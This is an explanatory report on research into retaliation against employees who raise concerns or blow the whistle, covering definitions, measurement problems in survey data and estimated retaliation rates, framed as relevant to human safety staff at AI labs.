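# Retaliation against employee voice and whistleblowing, and what the research implies for safety staff at AI labs

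## What counts as employee voice, whistleblowing and retaliation?

In organizational research, retaliation is harmful treatment of an employee for speaking up. The employee may have made a remark to a manager, signed a petition, complained to a compliance office or disclosed something to a newspaper, and the harm can range from being shunned to being fired. Researchers have gathered evidence on retaliation since the early 1980s, and much of the early evidence came from surveys of US federal employees. The same issue now arises at frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety staff, who work to find, measure or reduce the models' risks, will sometimes conclude that their employer should not do what it is about to do.

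### Exit, voice and loyalty

The basic vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes two things people can do when an organization they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty is attachment to the organization, which makes leaving harder. Hirschman later explained that he had assumed exit generally takes nothing from people who feel no loyalty, while voice typically takes time, effort and perhaps money, spent trying to influence the firm. He thought this reasoning was sound for normal times, but he took the protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings as a reminder that times are not always normal.

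Employees who leave a job usually lose income. Speaking up takes effort, and the employer can also punish them for it, which is retaliation.

Hirschman defined voice broadly, to include collective petitions, appeals over a manager's head and protests meant to stir public opinion. He admitted that the concept was "messy" and ranged from "faint grumbling to violent protest" (quoted in Bashshur and Oc, 2015, *When Voice Matters*). Later management scholars narrowed it. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of what happens after people speak up, counts only spoken or written words that are discretionary, constructive in intent, aimed at changing a work practice and addressed to someone inside the organization. Because this report also covers open letters and walkouts, it defines employee voice more broadly, as voluntarily speaking up at work with ideas, concerns or objections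 meant to change something. Collective voice is when several employees do this together, through a letter, petition, delegation, walkout or union.

Voice also differs by content. Suppose Ruth tests batteries for a power tool maker. If she suggests a quicker way to log her results, she is using promotive voice, which proposes an improvement. If she warns that next month's endurance test could start a fire while technicians are in the room, she is using prohibitive voice, which warns of harm or objects to an existing or planned practice. These terms come from Liang, Farh and Farh (2012), who expected prohibitive voice to be riskier for the speaker because a defensive listener may miss the good intention behind it. Burris (2012) instead distinguished challenging voice, which seeks to change a practice or decision, from supportive voice, which defends it. Both of Ruth's messages are challenging,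 while a colleague who defends the test plan is using supportive voice.

Supportive voice asks for no change, so it doesn't fit the general definition well, and Bashshur and Oc leave it out of their review for that reason. Nieberle and Fladerer point out that Maynes and Podsakoff (2014) use "prohibitive" for destructive voice that aims to block or hinder. Ruth's warning isn't destructive in this way, and prohibitive voice in the more common sense is well meant.

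### Whistleblowing

The standard definition of whistleblowing comes from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organization who reports "illegal, immoral or illegitimate" practices that the employer controls to a person or body that could do something about them.

Under Near and Miceli's definition, a former employee can be a whistleblower. The reported practice need not break any law, and the whistleblower judges whether it is illegitimate, though the organization's leaders may think it perfectly correct. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice, so she has to tell someone who can. The definition excludes suggestions for improving things that an employee merely dislikes. Ruth's idea about logging results is therefore not whistleblowing, but her warning about the fire could be, if she thinks it wrong to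 run the test with people in the room.

When Near and Miceli wrote, scholars disagreed about whether a whistleblower had to go outside the organization. Some held that only disclosure to an outsider counts. Others accepted internal complaints if they reached someone besides the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included both internal and external reports, arguing that any report shows that somebody knows of the wrongdoing and means to stop it, and that only research on all kinds of reporters could show whether the kinds differ. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, 2009) cites US federal survey figures in which over 78 percent of the employees who reported something questionable told their immediate supervisor. A strict definition would exclude most of those cases. The usual terms are now internal reporting, to someone in the organization, and external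 reporting, to a regulator, legislator, journalist or other outsider.

The two often happen in sequence. Near and Miceli cite an earlier set of case studies in which most corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal, complained internally first, and went outside only after being rebuffed and punished. Loyalty can keep an employee at the company and also lead her to take bad news to top management, because she believes they would want to know. This differs somewhat from what Hirschman's scheme might lead one to expect.

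Raising the alarm is part of some people's jobs. Near and Miceli give internal auditors and ombudsmen as examples, and mention a US Defense Department auditor who alleged that his employer transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's pricing of aircraft parts. Safety staff at AI labs are in a similar position, so they fit awkwardly into research on voice, which is discretionary by definition. A safety researcher who writes up a dangerous test result is doing her job, but she moves into voice if she keeps pressing after her managers have read the result and decided to proceed. People may disagree about when her job ends and voice begins. An official duty to report does not remove the danger, because, as Near and Miceli observe, there can also be unofficial pressure to keep quiet.

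Near and Miceli's main contribution was to treat whistleblowing as a process made up of four decisions, two by the observer and two by the organization:

1. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong. Clear evidence and a conflict with the observer's own values, or with the organization's stated ones, make a yes more likely.
2. The observer decides whether to report it. This depends on how serious it seems, whether she knows where to report it, whether she thinks reporting will work, and what it may cost her.
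3. The organization's leaders decide whether to stop the activity.
4. They decide what to do about the person who reported it.

On the second decision, whether to report, Near and Miceli used a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees federal employment. About 80 percent of respondents put effectiveness among the two things that would matter most to their decision, and about 40 percent put protection from retaliation there. The cycle can also repeat. An employee whose internal complaint fails may then report to an outsider, and one who suffers retaliation for reporting may blow the whistle again, this time on the retaliation.

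The model separates the third decision from the fourth. A company can cancel Ruth's test and still punish her, or run the test without harming her career.

### Retaliation

Retaliation has three parts: a protest, a harm, and a causal link between them. The protest can be any of the acts described so far, from a quiet objection to a press interview. The harm is anything that leaves the employee worse off at work. The causal link means that the harm would not have happened, or would have been milder, if the employee had kept silent.

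The harm ranges from ostracism and disparagement by managers or co-workers, through lost invitations, lost access to information and removal from projects, to bad appraisals, forced transfer, demotion and dismissal. Recorded employment decisions, such as an appraisal or a dismissal, are called formal retaliation, while loss of standing or influence without any sanction on file is called informal marginalization. Near and Miceli listed isolating whistleblowers and attacking their credibility separately from punishing them as an example to others, but under the three-part definition all of these are retaliation if the report caused them.

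Ruth's story shows how hard the boundaries can be. She tells her manager about the fire risk, and he does nothing.

This is not retaliation. He has rejected or neglected a message, and her own position is unchanged. We would want to know whether he is ignoring only this message or has stopped answering her on everything else, and whether he looked into the risk and had decent grounds for thinking her wrong. Being ignored may still affect her later. Bashshur and Oc cite a 1996 experiment by Hunton, Price and Hall in which people who gave their opinions produced 41 percent less when nobody acted on those opinions than when somebody did. If Ruth's work gets worse after the rebuff, a poor appraisal at the end of the year could be accurate and still trace back to her warning.

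Next, Ruth stops receiving invitations to the weekly planning meeting. This harms her if decisions that affect her work are made there, and the harm is a form of informal marginalization. Whether it is retaliation depends on why it happened. The organizer may have halved the invitation list, or the meeting may now cover a product she doesn't work on. It would help to know who else was dropped and when. The organizer may also say that Ruth kept reopening a settled question and that the problem was her manner. That explanation would be more convincing if colleagues who are just as insistent about popular causes had also been dropped. Even if nobody set out to punish her, her warning is still the cause if people leave her out because it made things uncomfortable.

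The company then moves Ruth to another team. A forced transfer is a formal decision, so there will be a record of it, but the recorded reason may not be the real one. Whether the transfer is retaliation depends partly on whether she asked for it, whether her pay, grade and prospects stay the same, and whether management planned the reorganization before she gave her warning. Suppose instead that Ruth had said she could not in conscience run the test, and her manager had found her other work at the same grade. Her protest plainly caused that transfer, but it is doubtful that the transfer harmed her. Moving her to a team with no budget and no say over testing would harm her even at full pay.

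Finally, the company dismisses her for sending a test schedule to her private email address so that she could work on it at home. She did break company rules, but the dismissal is still retaliation if the company would have kept a quiet employee who did the same. To judge that, one would need to know how it treated other people who sent themselves files, and whether someone found the email in a routine check or went looking for it after she spoke up. Her dismissal is probably retaliation if others only got a reminder, but if the company dismisses everyone who does this, it may be harsh without being retaliation. The case changes again if she sent the schedule to a safety regulator. The breach and the protest are then the same act, so the protest clearly led to the dismissal, and the remaining question is whether she was justified in disclosing the schedule.

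Each of these events could have an innocent explanation, but four in a row look worse than any one alone. They are not independent evidence, though, because a single quarrel with one manager could have caused all four. The causal link is so hard to prove in large part because the employer holds most of the facts that would settle the matter.

### Power and dependence

How freely an employer can treat Ruth this way depends partly on how much each side needs the other. The usual theory comes from a sociologist, Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, who held that power belongs to a relation and not to a person, so that it means little to call somebody powerful without saying over whom. One party depends on another more strongly the more it wants something the other controls, and less strongly the more easily it can get that thing elsewhere. Power is the amount of resistance that a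 party could overcome if it tried, and Emerson set it equal to the other side's dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

In Emerson's theory, one party's power advantage over another is the difference between how much each depends on the other. He gave the example of an employee who can easily find another job and so depends less on the current employer. In Hirschman's terms, voice (speaking up) is safer when exit (leaving) is easy.

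Emerson also identified the four ways a weaker party can narrow the gap. An employee can care less about what the employer offers, find it elsewhere, make the employer value her contribution more, or deny the employer alternatives to her. Emerson linked the last of these to forming coalitions. For example, a whole test department that acts together is harder to replace than one tester.

Near and Miceli applied Emerson's theory to whistleblowing. They predicted that an organization would be slower to punish an employee it depends on, and quicker to punish anyone who challenges a practice it depends on. They also expected large organizations to retaliate more, because they can more easily reassign one person's duties. These were proposals for research, with little evidence to support them. The one earlier test they cite of the first prediction used crude measures and gave mixed results. Emerson's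 theory also describes what a party could do, and an employer fully able to punish Ruth may not want to.

### Two research traditions

Scholars of voice and scholars of whistleblowing both trace their subject to Hirschman, and both study workers who try to speak up. But they have tended to ignore each other, according to *Whistleblowing as escalating voice*, a book chapter written to join the two fields.

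Near and Miceli wrote that until recently people had looked at whistleblowing only as a matter of law and policy, with courts, legislators and the press asking what protection a whistleblower deserved. Researchers who take this approach start with the wrongdoing and treat the organization as a possible culprit. *Standing Up or Standing By* (2005), a review of the field, lists its main questions as who blows the whistle, who suffers retaliation and who succeeds in stopping the wrongdoing.

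Research on voice developed largely within organizational behavior, which studied how firms could get useful ideas from their staff. LSE's *The HR literature won't give you a complete picture of employee voice* criticizes that field for defining voice as an individual passing ideas to management for the organization's benefit, which leaves out collective representation. Elizabeth Morrison's widely used reviews work with a similar definition, and the most recent deliberately excludes external whistleblowing, according to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*. With voice defined as good for the firm, scholars mostly asked what encourages it. Nieberle and Fladerer note that interest in how speaking up affects the speaker has picked up only recently, after some fifty years of research.

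Most of the evidence on outright punishment concerns people who reported wrongdoing, while most of the evidence on subtler reactions concerns people who made suggestions or raised concerns with a boss. An engineer who thinks a lawful product launch is reckless doesn't fit fully into either group. If she tells her manager, a voice scholar would classify it as prohibitive voice. If she tells a journalist, it would no longer count as voice, and it would count as whistleblowing only if she thinks the launch is immoral and not just unwise.

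## How is retaliation measured, and how far can self-reports be trusted?

Most published figures on retaliation come from self-reports. Researchers ask employees whether they reported wrongdoing, then ask those who did whether anyone punished them for it. The retaliation rate is the share who say yes. In *Whistle-Blowing*, Near and Miceli (1996) examined whether it is a myth that most whistleblowers suffer retaliation. The answer depends heavily on which people researchers ask and how they ask them.

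### Where the figures come from

Researchers get data on retaliation from four main sources: surveys of ordinary employees, whistleblowers who have already come forward, official complaints and court cases, and employers' own records.

A random survey picks people by chance from a whole workforce. It is the best way to estimate how common retaliation is, because employees who reported wrongdoing without trouble are as likely to be selected as those who were treated badly. It needs many respondents, since only some employees will have seen wrongdoing and fewer will have reported it. *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) presents results from a well-known series of employee surveys, run since 1994 by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit for people who run corporate ethics programs. The recent surveys aren't strictly random, because since 2017 the Initiative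 has collected answers only through online panels, whose members typically sign up to fill in questionnaires.

Researchers find known whistleblowers through support groups, lawyers, campaigners and the press. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organization, interviewed more than 150 survivors of sexual assault in the US military, and noted that the 22 men among them did not reflect the make-up of victims as a whole. Long interviews like these can show what retaliation consists of and the order in which it happens. They can't show how common it is, because people who faced no retaliation have little reason to talk to a campaigner.

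Agency complaints and court cases have an advantage over surveys because an outsider may have tested both sides' evidence. But they leave out everyone who never filed, including people who didn't know they could, couldn't afford a lawyer or settled first. They also rarely capture informal marginalization, since being dropped from a meeting, for example, seldom supports a legal claim on its own. A rise in complaints may reflect more retaliation or just better publicity for the complaints office. When an employee loses her case, it may be only because she could not prove her employer's motive.

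Employers' records include hotline logs, appraisals, pay, transfers and dismissals. They don't depend on anyone's memory, and they cover people who have since left. However, they give only the employer's stated reasons for its decisions. They also don't show when colleagues stop speaking to someone, and they may not include concerns that an employee mentions informally to her boss.

### Who gets counted

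The retaliation rate depends heavily on which group it is a percentage of. In the newest US figures, from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), 46 percent of employees had observed misconduct, 64 percent of those observers had reported it, and 49 percent of those reporters perceived retaliation. The reporters who perceived retaliation were therefore about 31 percent of observers and 14 percent of all employees.

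Retaliation rates are usually calculated only among people who reported, which leaves out anyone whom threats kept quiet. A manager whose threats stopped a whole department from reporting would add no cases to the rate. RAND's *Perceived Retaliation Against Military Sexual Assault Victims* makes this point about surveys in the US armed forces that ask only official reporters about retaliation. In the Ethics Research Center's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015), which draws on the Initiative's 2013 US survey, 53 percent of employees who had not reported misconduct cited fear or knowledge of retaliation as a reason.

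Selection can distort estimates even more. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation, so the true rate is 20 percent. Half of the 200 victims then join a support group, as do one in ten of the other 800, so the group has 100 victims and 80 others. If a researcher surveys all 180 members and everyone answers truthfully, 100 of them, or 56 percent, will say they suffered retaliation. The estimate is too high only because victims were five times as likely to join.

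A bigger group would give the same answer. If a share *p* of reporters suffer retaliation, and victims are *k* times as likely as other reporters to join, then the share of victims in the group is

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20 percent, the group's figure is 33 percent when *k* is 2 and 71 percent when *k* is 10. A researcher who knew *k* could calculate the true rate, but she normally sees only the 56 percent. A true rate of 38 percent could produce that same figure if victims were only twice as likely to join.

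Surveys of employed people have the opposite bias. The Initiative includes only respondents who currently work at least 20 hours a week for one employer. If 60 of the 200 victims lost their jobs and haven't found new ones, the survey misses the people who suffered most. It can reach only 140 victims among 940 reporters, so the rate falls to 15 percent. An employer that surveys its own staff misses everyone it has dismissed, including those who quickly found work elsewhere.

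### What an employee can know

People forget some slights, which makes retaliation look less common, and misremember older events as falling within the period the researcher asked about, which makes it look more common. That period can also be too short. *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) cites an earlier finding by its publisher, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, that the first retaliation comes within three weeks of a report and that further retaliation generally follows over the next 12 months or longer. Many of the survey's questions cover only the past 12 months. An employee who reported something a week before the survey may truthfully answer that she has not faced retaliation, even if she faces it later.

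Motive is even harder to report accurately, because employees answering a survey have to judge it without the facts their employer holds. If Ruth, the battery tester, already expects trouble, she may think she is invited to fewer meetings because of her fire warning, when invitations were cut for half the department. She may instead trust her manager and accept his explanation that the cause was a reorganization, when he wanted to exclude her.

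An employee who speaks up will never hear about some of the harms she suffers. Her manager may leave her name off a promotion list, give a lukewarm reference over the phone, or recommend someone else for a project she didn't know existed. However honest and careful she is, she can't report what she doesn't know about. Self-reports therefore probably understate informal marginalization, because so much of it consists of opportunities withheld without her knowledge.

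Another problem arises when the same person reports both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In its 2013 survey, the Ethics Research Center found that 4 percent of reporters suffered retaliation in companies with the most effective ethics programs, against 53 percent in companies without effective ones, and concluded that good programs mean less retaliation. But the same employees had rated the programs, and one of the six marks of an effective program was freedom to question management without fear. An employee whose boss has punished her for a report is unlikely to say she has that freedom, so part of the gap is built into the measure. Unhappy employees may also rate everything lower, including the training and the advice line. The programs may still help, but a comparison like this can't show how much.

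Question wording also affects how much retaliation a survey finds. If a researcher asks only, "Did you experience retaliation?", respondents apply their own definitions, and some will think the word too strong for being left out of lunch. A list of specific behaviors helps people remember incidents and identifies more of them, including some unrelated to the employee's report.

### The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's moving figure

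The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's US retaliation rate rose from 13 percent in 2007 to 22 percent in 2013, 44 percent in 2017 and 79 percent in 2020. Its press release, *Global Workplace Survey*, announced the 2017 result with the headline that retaliation had doubled. Taken at face value, these figures mean that punishment for reporting became more than three times as common between 2013 and 2020.

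In 2013 the Ethics & Compliance Initiative collected answers both by telephone and online, but from 2017 it used only online panels, so the doubling coincided with a change in method. In 2020 it also replaced the choice of yes or no with three options. People could answer that they had faced retaliation every time they reported something, only some of the time, or never, and the Initiative counted both of the first two answers as a yes. An employee who had made four reports and faced retaliation over one of them might have answered no to the old question, but the new options would lead her to answer yes. The Initiative made a similar change to its question on whether people had reported misconduct, and acknowledged in a footnote that this might account for the difference over time. Its footnote on retaliation describes the new options but doesn't include that warning.

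Some of the rise could be real. The survey took place in August and September 2020, and the pandemic may have made workplaces worse. The retaliation rate was 86 percent among US employees whose organization had gone through at least one major change and 54 percent among the rest.

Other details give reason for doubt. The rate was 92 percent among top managers and 45 percent among employees with no management role, the reverse of what one would expect if power protects people. Top managers, a category meant for chief executives and their immediate circle, made up 12 percent of the US respondents, which looks high. It is also strange that exactly 19 percent reported each of four different harms: a poor performance review, an unfavorable assignment, theft of their belongings and damage to their property. Careless clicking would produce uniform numbers like these, but that doesn't prove it happened.

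The Ethics & Compliance Initiative has since published other figures for 2020. Its *Stat of the Week* (2022) gave 82 percent for US employees, and its December 2024 report gave 66 percent.

| US survey year | Retaliation, 2021 report | Retaliation, 2024 report | Reporting of misconduct, 2021 report | Reporting of misconduct, 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44% | not given | 69% | 75% |
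| 2020 | 79% | 66% | 86% | 71% |
| 2023 | – | 49% | – | 64% |

The two reports even give opposite trends for employees' willingness to report misconduct between 2017 and 2020. It rose sharply according to the 2021 report but fell slightly according to the 2024 report. The 2024 report does not explain the revision, but a likely cause is a new way of counting. The 2021 report took its retaliation and reporting rates from a general question about misconduct. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative based its 2023 global rates on 26 specific types of misconduct, and said it could give no global trend before 2020 because it had updated the questions. The global retaliation rate for 2020 was also revised down, from 61 percent in the 2021 report to 46 percent in the 2023 report, as summarized by Jaclyn Jaeger for the legal site JD Supra.

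These gaps are much larger than sampling error. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative puts the margin of error for its 2023 US sample of 2,845 people at 1.8 percentage points. Only about 840 of them would have both observed and reported misconduct, so the margin for retaliation is about 3.4 points. The US figures for 2020 differ by up to 16 points. The fall from 66 to 49 percent between 2020 and 2023 is the safest comparison, because the Initiative published both numbers together as a trend. The climb from 22 to 79 percent is not good evidence that employers had become more likely to retaliate.

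### The Defense Department's two figures

The US Defense Department asks service members who reported a sexual assault what happened to them afterwards. Reporting an assault is very different from an engineer objecting to a product launch, but the department has taken unusual care to distinguish retaliation from behavior that is merely unpleasant.

From 2006, Defense Department surveys consistently found that more than half of the women who reported unwanted sexual contact perceived some retaliation. In 2015 the Secretary of Defense called for more detail, and specialists from across the services helped to design new questions. The questions cover professional reprisal (an adverse career decision by leadership), ostracism (exclusion) and maltreatment (including threats, force and other abuse). A respondent who reports any of these behaviors is then asked follow-up questions, including why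 she thinks it happened. The department counts the behavior as retaliation only if her answers match the motives in military law and policy. To count as reprisal, for example, she must believe that leaders acted because of her report and not because of her conduct or performance.

The measured rate of retaliation varies about threefold depending on the definition. In 2018 the Department of Defense found that 64 percent of women who had reported an assault experienced behavior in line with retaliation, while 21 percent experienced behavior that also met the legal criteria. The newest edition, *2025 Workplace Experiences Survey* (Klauberg, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026), shows much the same pattern. Among active-duty women who reported, 17 percent described behavior that met the legal criteria and another 36 percent described retaliatory behavior that did not, for a total of 53 percent. For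 men, the figures were 19 and 38 percent, for a total of 57 percent.

The share meeting the criteria was lower in 2025 than in 2023. Comparison with 2018 is less reliable because the department has since replaced its long questionnaire on sexual assault with a simpler measure of unwanted sexual contact, which changes who counts as a victim.

The "met the legal criteria" category relies on respondents' own unchecked accounts of both the behavior and the motive. Klauberg and colleagues stress that only an investigation can establish whether prohibited retaliation took place. The stricter figure will include some people who are wrong about the motive and exclude others who suffered retaliation but could not tell why people were treating them badly. It also excludes harm that nobody meant as punishment, as when colleagues avoid someone because her report made things awkward.

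The wider figure also has gaps. In its strategy on retaliation, the Department of Defense acknowledged that reprisal, ostracism and maltreatment don't cover every form of retaliation, such as a peer acting against an alleged victim to discourage her from taking part in a prosecution. Neither figure can include harm that the victim never noticed, so 17 percent should not be treated as the minimum or 53 percent as the maximum.

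### Better designs

One improvement is to compare reporters with people who saw the same kind of wrongdoing and kept quiet. Suppose that 30 percent of reporters get a worse appraisal in the following year, as do 20 percent of silent observers. If the two groups were otherwise alike, reporting would account for the ten-point difference, and nobody would have to guess at a motive. But the groups are seldom alike. Some reporters were already quarrelling with their boss, which would exaggerate the effect. Others spoke up because they felt secure in their jobs, which would make the effect look smaller.

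RAND made this kind of comparison among female victims of sexual assault in the military. Perceived retaliation, both social and professional, was highest among those who filed an official report, but some women who told no one also perceived it. RAND suggests that the perpetrator, or someone the perpetrator confided in, may have been responsible. Some women may also have mistaken unrelated mistreatment for retaliation. If so, women who filed a report would make the same mistake, and subtracting the rate among those who told no one from the rate among those who reported would partly correct for it.

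When retaliation is rare, researchers can instead select people who suffered it and compare them with similar people who didn't, as in a case-control study of internal auditors. This design can show which circumstances are associated with retaliation, but not how common it is, because the researcher chooses how many victims to include.

Some studies of voice address the single-source problem by asking both the employee and the manager. The employee reports how often she raises concerns, and the manager separately rates her performance, so an employee's bad mood can't produce the whole correlation by itself. But a low rating may be a fair judgment or may itself be retaliation, and the manager is not a reliable source on which it is and may not know himself.

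An experiment can show whether speaking up causes worse treatment. A researcher might give a few hundred managers the same employee file, except that a randomly chosen half would also read that the employee had objected to a product launch. If that half recommended smaller bonuses on average, the objection caused the difference, because the versions were assigned at random. A similar test could send employers matched job applications that differ only in whether the applicant had once reported a former employer. The employee-file experiment can't reproduce a real manager with a deadline, a grudge and several months to act on it. It also can't measure how often retaliation happens in actual workplaces.

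A researcher could link a company's log of concerns to its personnel records on appraisals, pay, promotion and departures, then track each reporter for a few years before and after the report, alongside similar colleagues who had not reported anything. This could reveal missed promotions that the employee never knew about, and it would keep people in the data after they lost their jobs. The earlier years matter because if Ruth's ratings were already falling before she reported, her warning can't have caused that fall, and she may even have reported partly because she saw dismissal coming.

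Such a study would still miss any concerns or slights that were never recorded. It also needs the employer's cooperation. Companies that open their files to researchers are probably not typical, and a company that has been punishing its critics has good reason to refuse.

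## How often are people punished for speaking up, and how often without being dismissed?

Without personnel records of that kind, the best estimates of retaliation come from asking employees. In most broad workplace surveys, between a fifth and two-fifths of people who report wrongdoing say that someone treated them badly for it, and few of them say they lost their jobs. Researchers who instead study known whistleblowers, identified through support lines or fraud cases, find that most suffer retaliation and many lose their jobs.

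### Broad surveys

The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) has surveyed federal employees about reprisals since 1980. In that year's survey, 55 percent of employees who reported wrongdoing and were identified said nothing happened to them as a result, and about 11 percent said they got credit for it, according to MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

After the 1992 survey, MSPB noted that the share of employees claiming reprisal had risen. MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares that survey (13,432 respondents) with one from 2010 (about 42,000). Among reporters whose identity became known, 37 percent in 1992 and 44 percent in 2010 said that nothing happened to them. In both years, 36 to 37 percent said that management had threatened them with reprisal or carried it out in the past 12 months. On a separate question about actual reprisal, the 2010 figure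 was 22 percent.

These rates leave out people who reported without anyone finding out. In 2010, only 43 percent of federal employees who had made a report said that others knew it came from them. If nobody retaliated against the rest, about 15 percent of everyone who reported faced a reprisal or a threat of one. That was roughly 400 people, or 1 percent of everyone who took the survey. Many more employees believe that reprisals happen. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* cites MSPB figures showing that perceptions of reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1 percent in 2010 to 14.3 percent in 2016. Those figures appear to cover all employees and to include what they saw happen to others, so many people may have reported the same reprisal.

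The largest Australian study of the period found a similar rate. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) presents a survey of 7,663 officials in 118 agencies, including 877 who had reported public-interest wrongdoing when doing so wasn't part of their job and who answered questions about how they were treated afterwards. Of these 877, about 22 percent said that managers, co-workers or both treated them badly because of the report. Another 46 percent noticed no change from either group, and the remaining third or so were treated better by at least one group and no worse by the other.

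Agencies varied widely around that average. Among the 55 agencies with at least ten reporters of any kind, the share who said management treated them badly ranged from close to zero to 46 percent. Some of this spread must be chance, since in an agency with ten reporters, one or two people's answers can change the share by 10 or 20 percentage points.

The successor study, *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019), found a much higher rate. It surveyed 17,778 people in 46 public, private and not-for-profit organizations in Australia and New Zealand in 2017 and 2018. Of the 5,055 who had reported wrongdoing, 42 percent felt that management or colleagues had treated them badly. Managers and governance staff, who had less reason to exaggerate, put the figure at 34 percent for the cases they had dealt with or knew about.

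The two studies covered different groups, so the rise from 22 to 42 percent doesn't show that treatment became almost twice as bad in a decade. The 42 percent includes people who complained only about personal matters, such as bullying or an unfair selection process, who are excluded from the 22 percent. In Brown's breakdown of consequences by type of complaint, only 676 of about 3,800 reporters had raised a purely public-interest matter. The later study also covers private companies and lets people describe what happened at a previous employer. But most of the participating organizations already had a strong interest in handling whistleblowing well, so the rate elsewhere could be higher.

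Other surveys of employees give similar or lower figures. In the 2011 edition of the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's US survey, 22 percent of employees who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation, according to CFA Institute. The Initiative's later figures are higher, but they are hard to compare with this one because its methods changed. *Whistle blowers face retaliation* reports that about 8 percent of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct said they faced retaliation. Reporting is an auditor's job, which may explain some of the difference.

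### Known whistleblowers

Of the 394 whistleblowers the sociologist Joyce Rothschild studied, employers had fired or forced out 69 percent of those who reported internally and 84 percent of those who went outside. Her sample was based on people who had called a whistleblower support service, as she explained in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, a 2005 interview with Down To Earth. The service got nearly 1,000 calls after *Parade* magazine printed its number in a short article about whistleblowers in the early 1990s, and the man who ran it shared the callers' numbers with her.

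Corporate fraud cases look about as bad. Employees exposed 27 of the large US corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. The employee stayed anonymous in 37 percent of those cases and was identified in the other 17. Of the 17 identified employees, 14 (82 percent) lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. The figure combines these outcomes, so it doesn't show how many were fired. In 29 percent of the 17 cases, there was also a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal. Some of those employees may have lost their jobs because they had complained internally, while others may have exposed the fraud because they were angry at losing their jobs.

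Brown's 2008 study also included about 140 whistleblowers from 15 of the agencies, who had answered calls for volunteers from their own agency or an outside integrity body. Of these, 66 percent said they had suffered deliberate bad treatment or harm.

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The Australian study is especially useful because it applied both methods to the same workplaces. In the 15 agencies that supplied the volunteers, the broad employee survey found that about 22 percent of whistleblowers were badly treated, almost the same as in the survey overall. Among the volunteers, the figure was three times as high. By the formula for selection bias in the previous section, selection alone would produce that gap if badly treated whistleblowers were about seven times as likely to volunteer as the others. This seems plausible because, as Brown points out, people are less likely to answer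 such a call once the experience is no longer a large part of their lives.

Selection may be only part of the explanation. The volunteers had reported between mid-2002 and mid-2004, so many were further through the process than someone who had reported a month before the employee survey. That survey also reached only people who still worked for the agency.

Brown estimated how much those missing people could change the result. In Queensland, 6.4 percent of public employees left over the two years the survey covered. If whistleblowers were twice as common among the leavers as among the staff who stayed (24 percent against 12), and every whistleblower who left had suffered for reporting, the share of whistleblowers treated badly would rise from 22 percent to about 30 percent. Brown considers these assumptions too pessimistic.

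The same assumptions give a rough ceiling for job loss. For every 100 employees who stayed, there would be 12 whistleblowers, plus about 1.5 among the people who left. Even if employers had pushed out all of those 1.5, only about 11 percent of whistleblowers would have lost their jobs this way, compared with 69 to 84 percent of Rothschild's callers. For selection alone to explain the gap between 11 and 69 percent, whistleblowers who had lost their jobs would have to be about 18 times as likely as other whistleblowers to end up in her sample. That is conceivable for a support line. But an Australian public servant is generally harder to dismiss than an American in a private company, so the true rate among whistleblowers where Rothschild's callers worked could well have been above 11 percent.

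In a 1996 review, Near and Miceli argued that myths about whistleblowers survive partly because scholars in different fields don't combine their results. The workforce surveys, the better guide to overall rates, mostly suggest that retaliation is common but that most people who report wrongdoing escape it.

### What form it takes

Two of these studies break retaliation down by form. MSPB reports each form as a percentage of the roughly 400 people who perceived a reprisal or a threat. The table shows those percentages multiplied by 36 percent, which gives shares of all the federal reporters whose identity became known. The Australian column covers all the volunteers, including those who suffered no harm.

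| Form of retaliation | MSPB, US federal reporters, 2010 | Brown, Australian volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, harassment or intimidation | 20% (verbal only) | 43% |
| Shunning or ostracism | 23% | 29% |
| Poor appraisal | 18% | 17% |
| Denial of promotion | 14% | 17% |
| Denial of training | 14% | 15% |
| Unwanted transfer | 11% | 17% |
| Little or no work | not given | 15% |
| Demotion | 5% | 4% |
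| Suspension | 5% | 5% |
| Dismissal | 3% | 6% |

In both columns, shunning is several times as common as dismissal. Brown's 2019 study found a similar pattern, with about 82 percent of people who reported wrongdoing describing at least one informal consequence and 49 percent describing a formal one. Dismissal was among the less common harms.

MSPB surveys only current government employees, so it misses nearly everyone whom an agency fired. It found it odd that anyone in the 2010 sample reported being fired, since the government must have reinstated or rehired them. The 2019 study is better in this respect, because a quarter of its reporters were describing a former employer. However, its informal consequences include stress and falling work performance, harms that an employee can suffer without anyone excluding her, so the 82 percent doesn't measure informal marginalization.

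Despite these problems, shunning is probably more common than dismissal. Even if 11 percent of whistleblowers lost their jobs, as on Brown's pessimistic assumptions, dismissal would be less than half as common as shunning is in the table.

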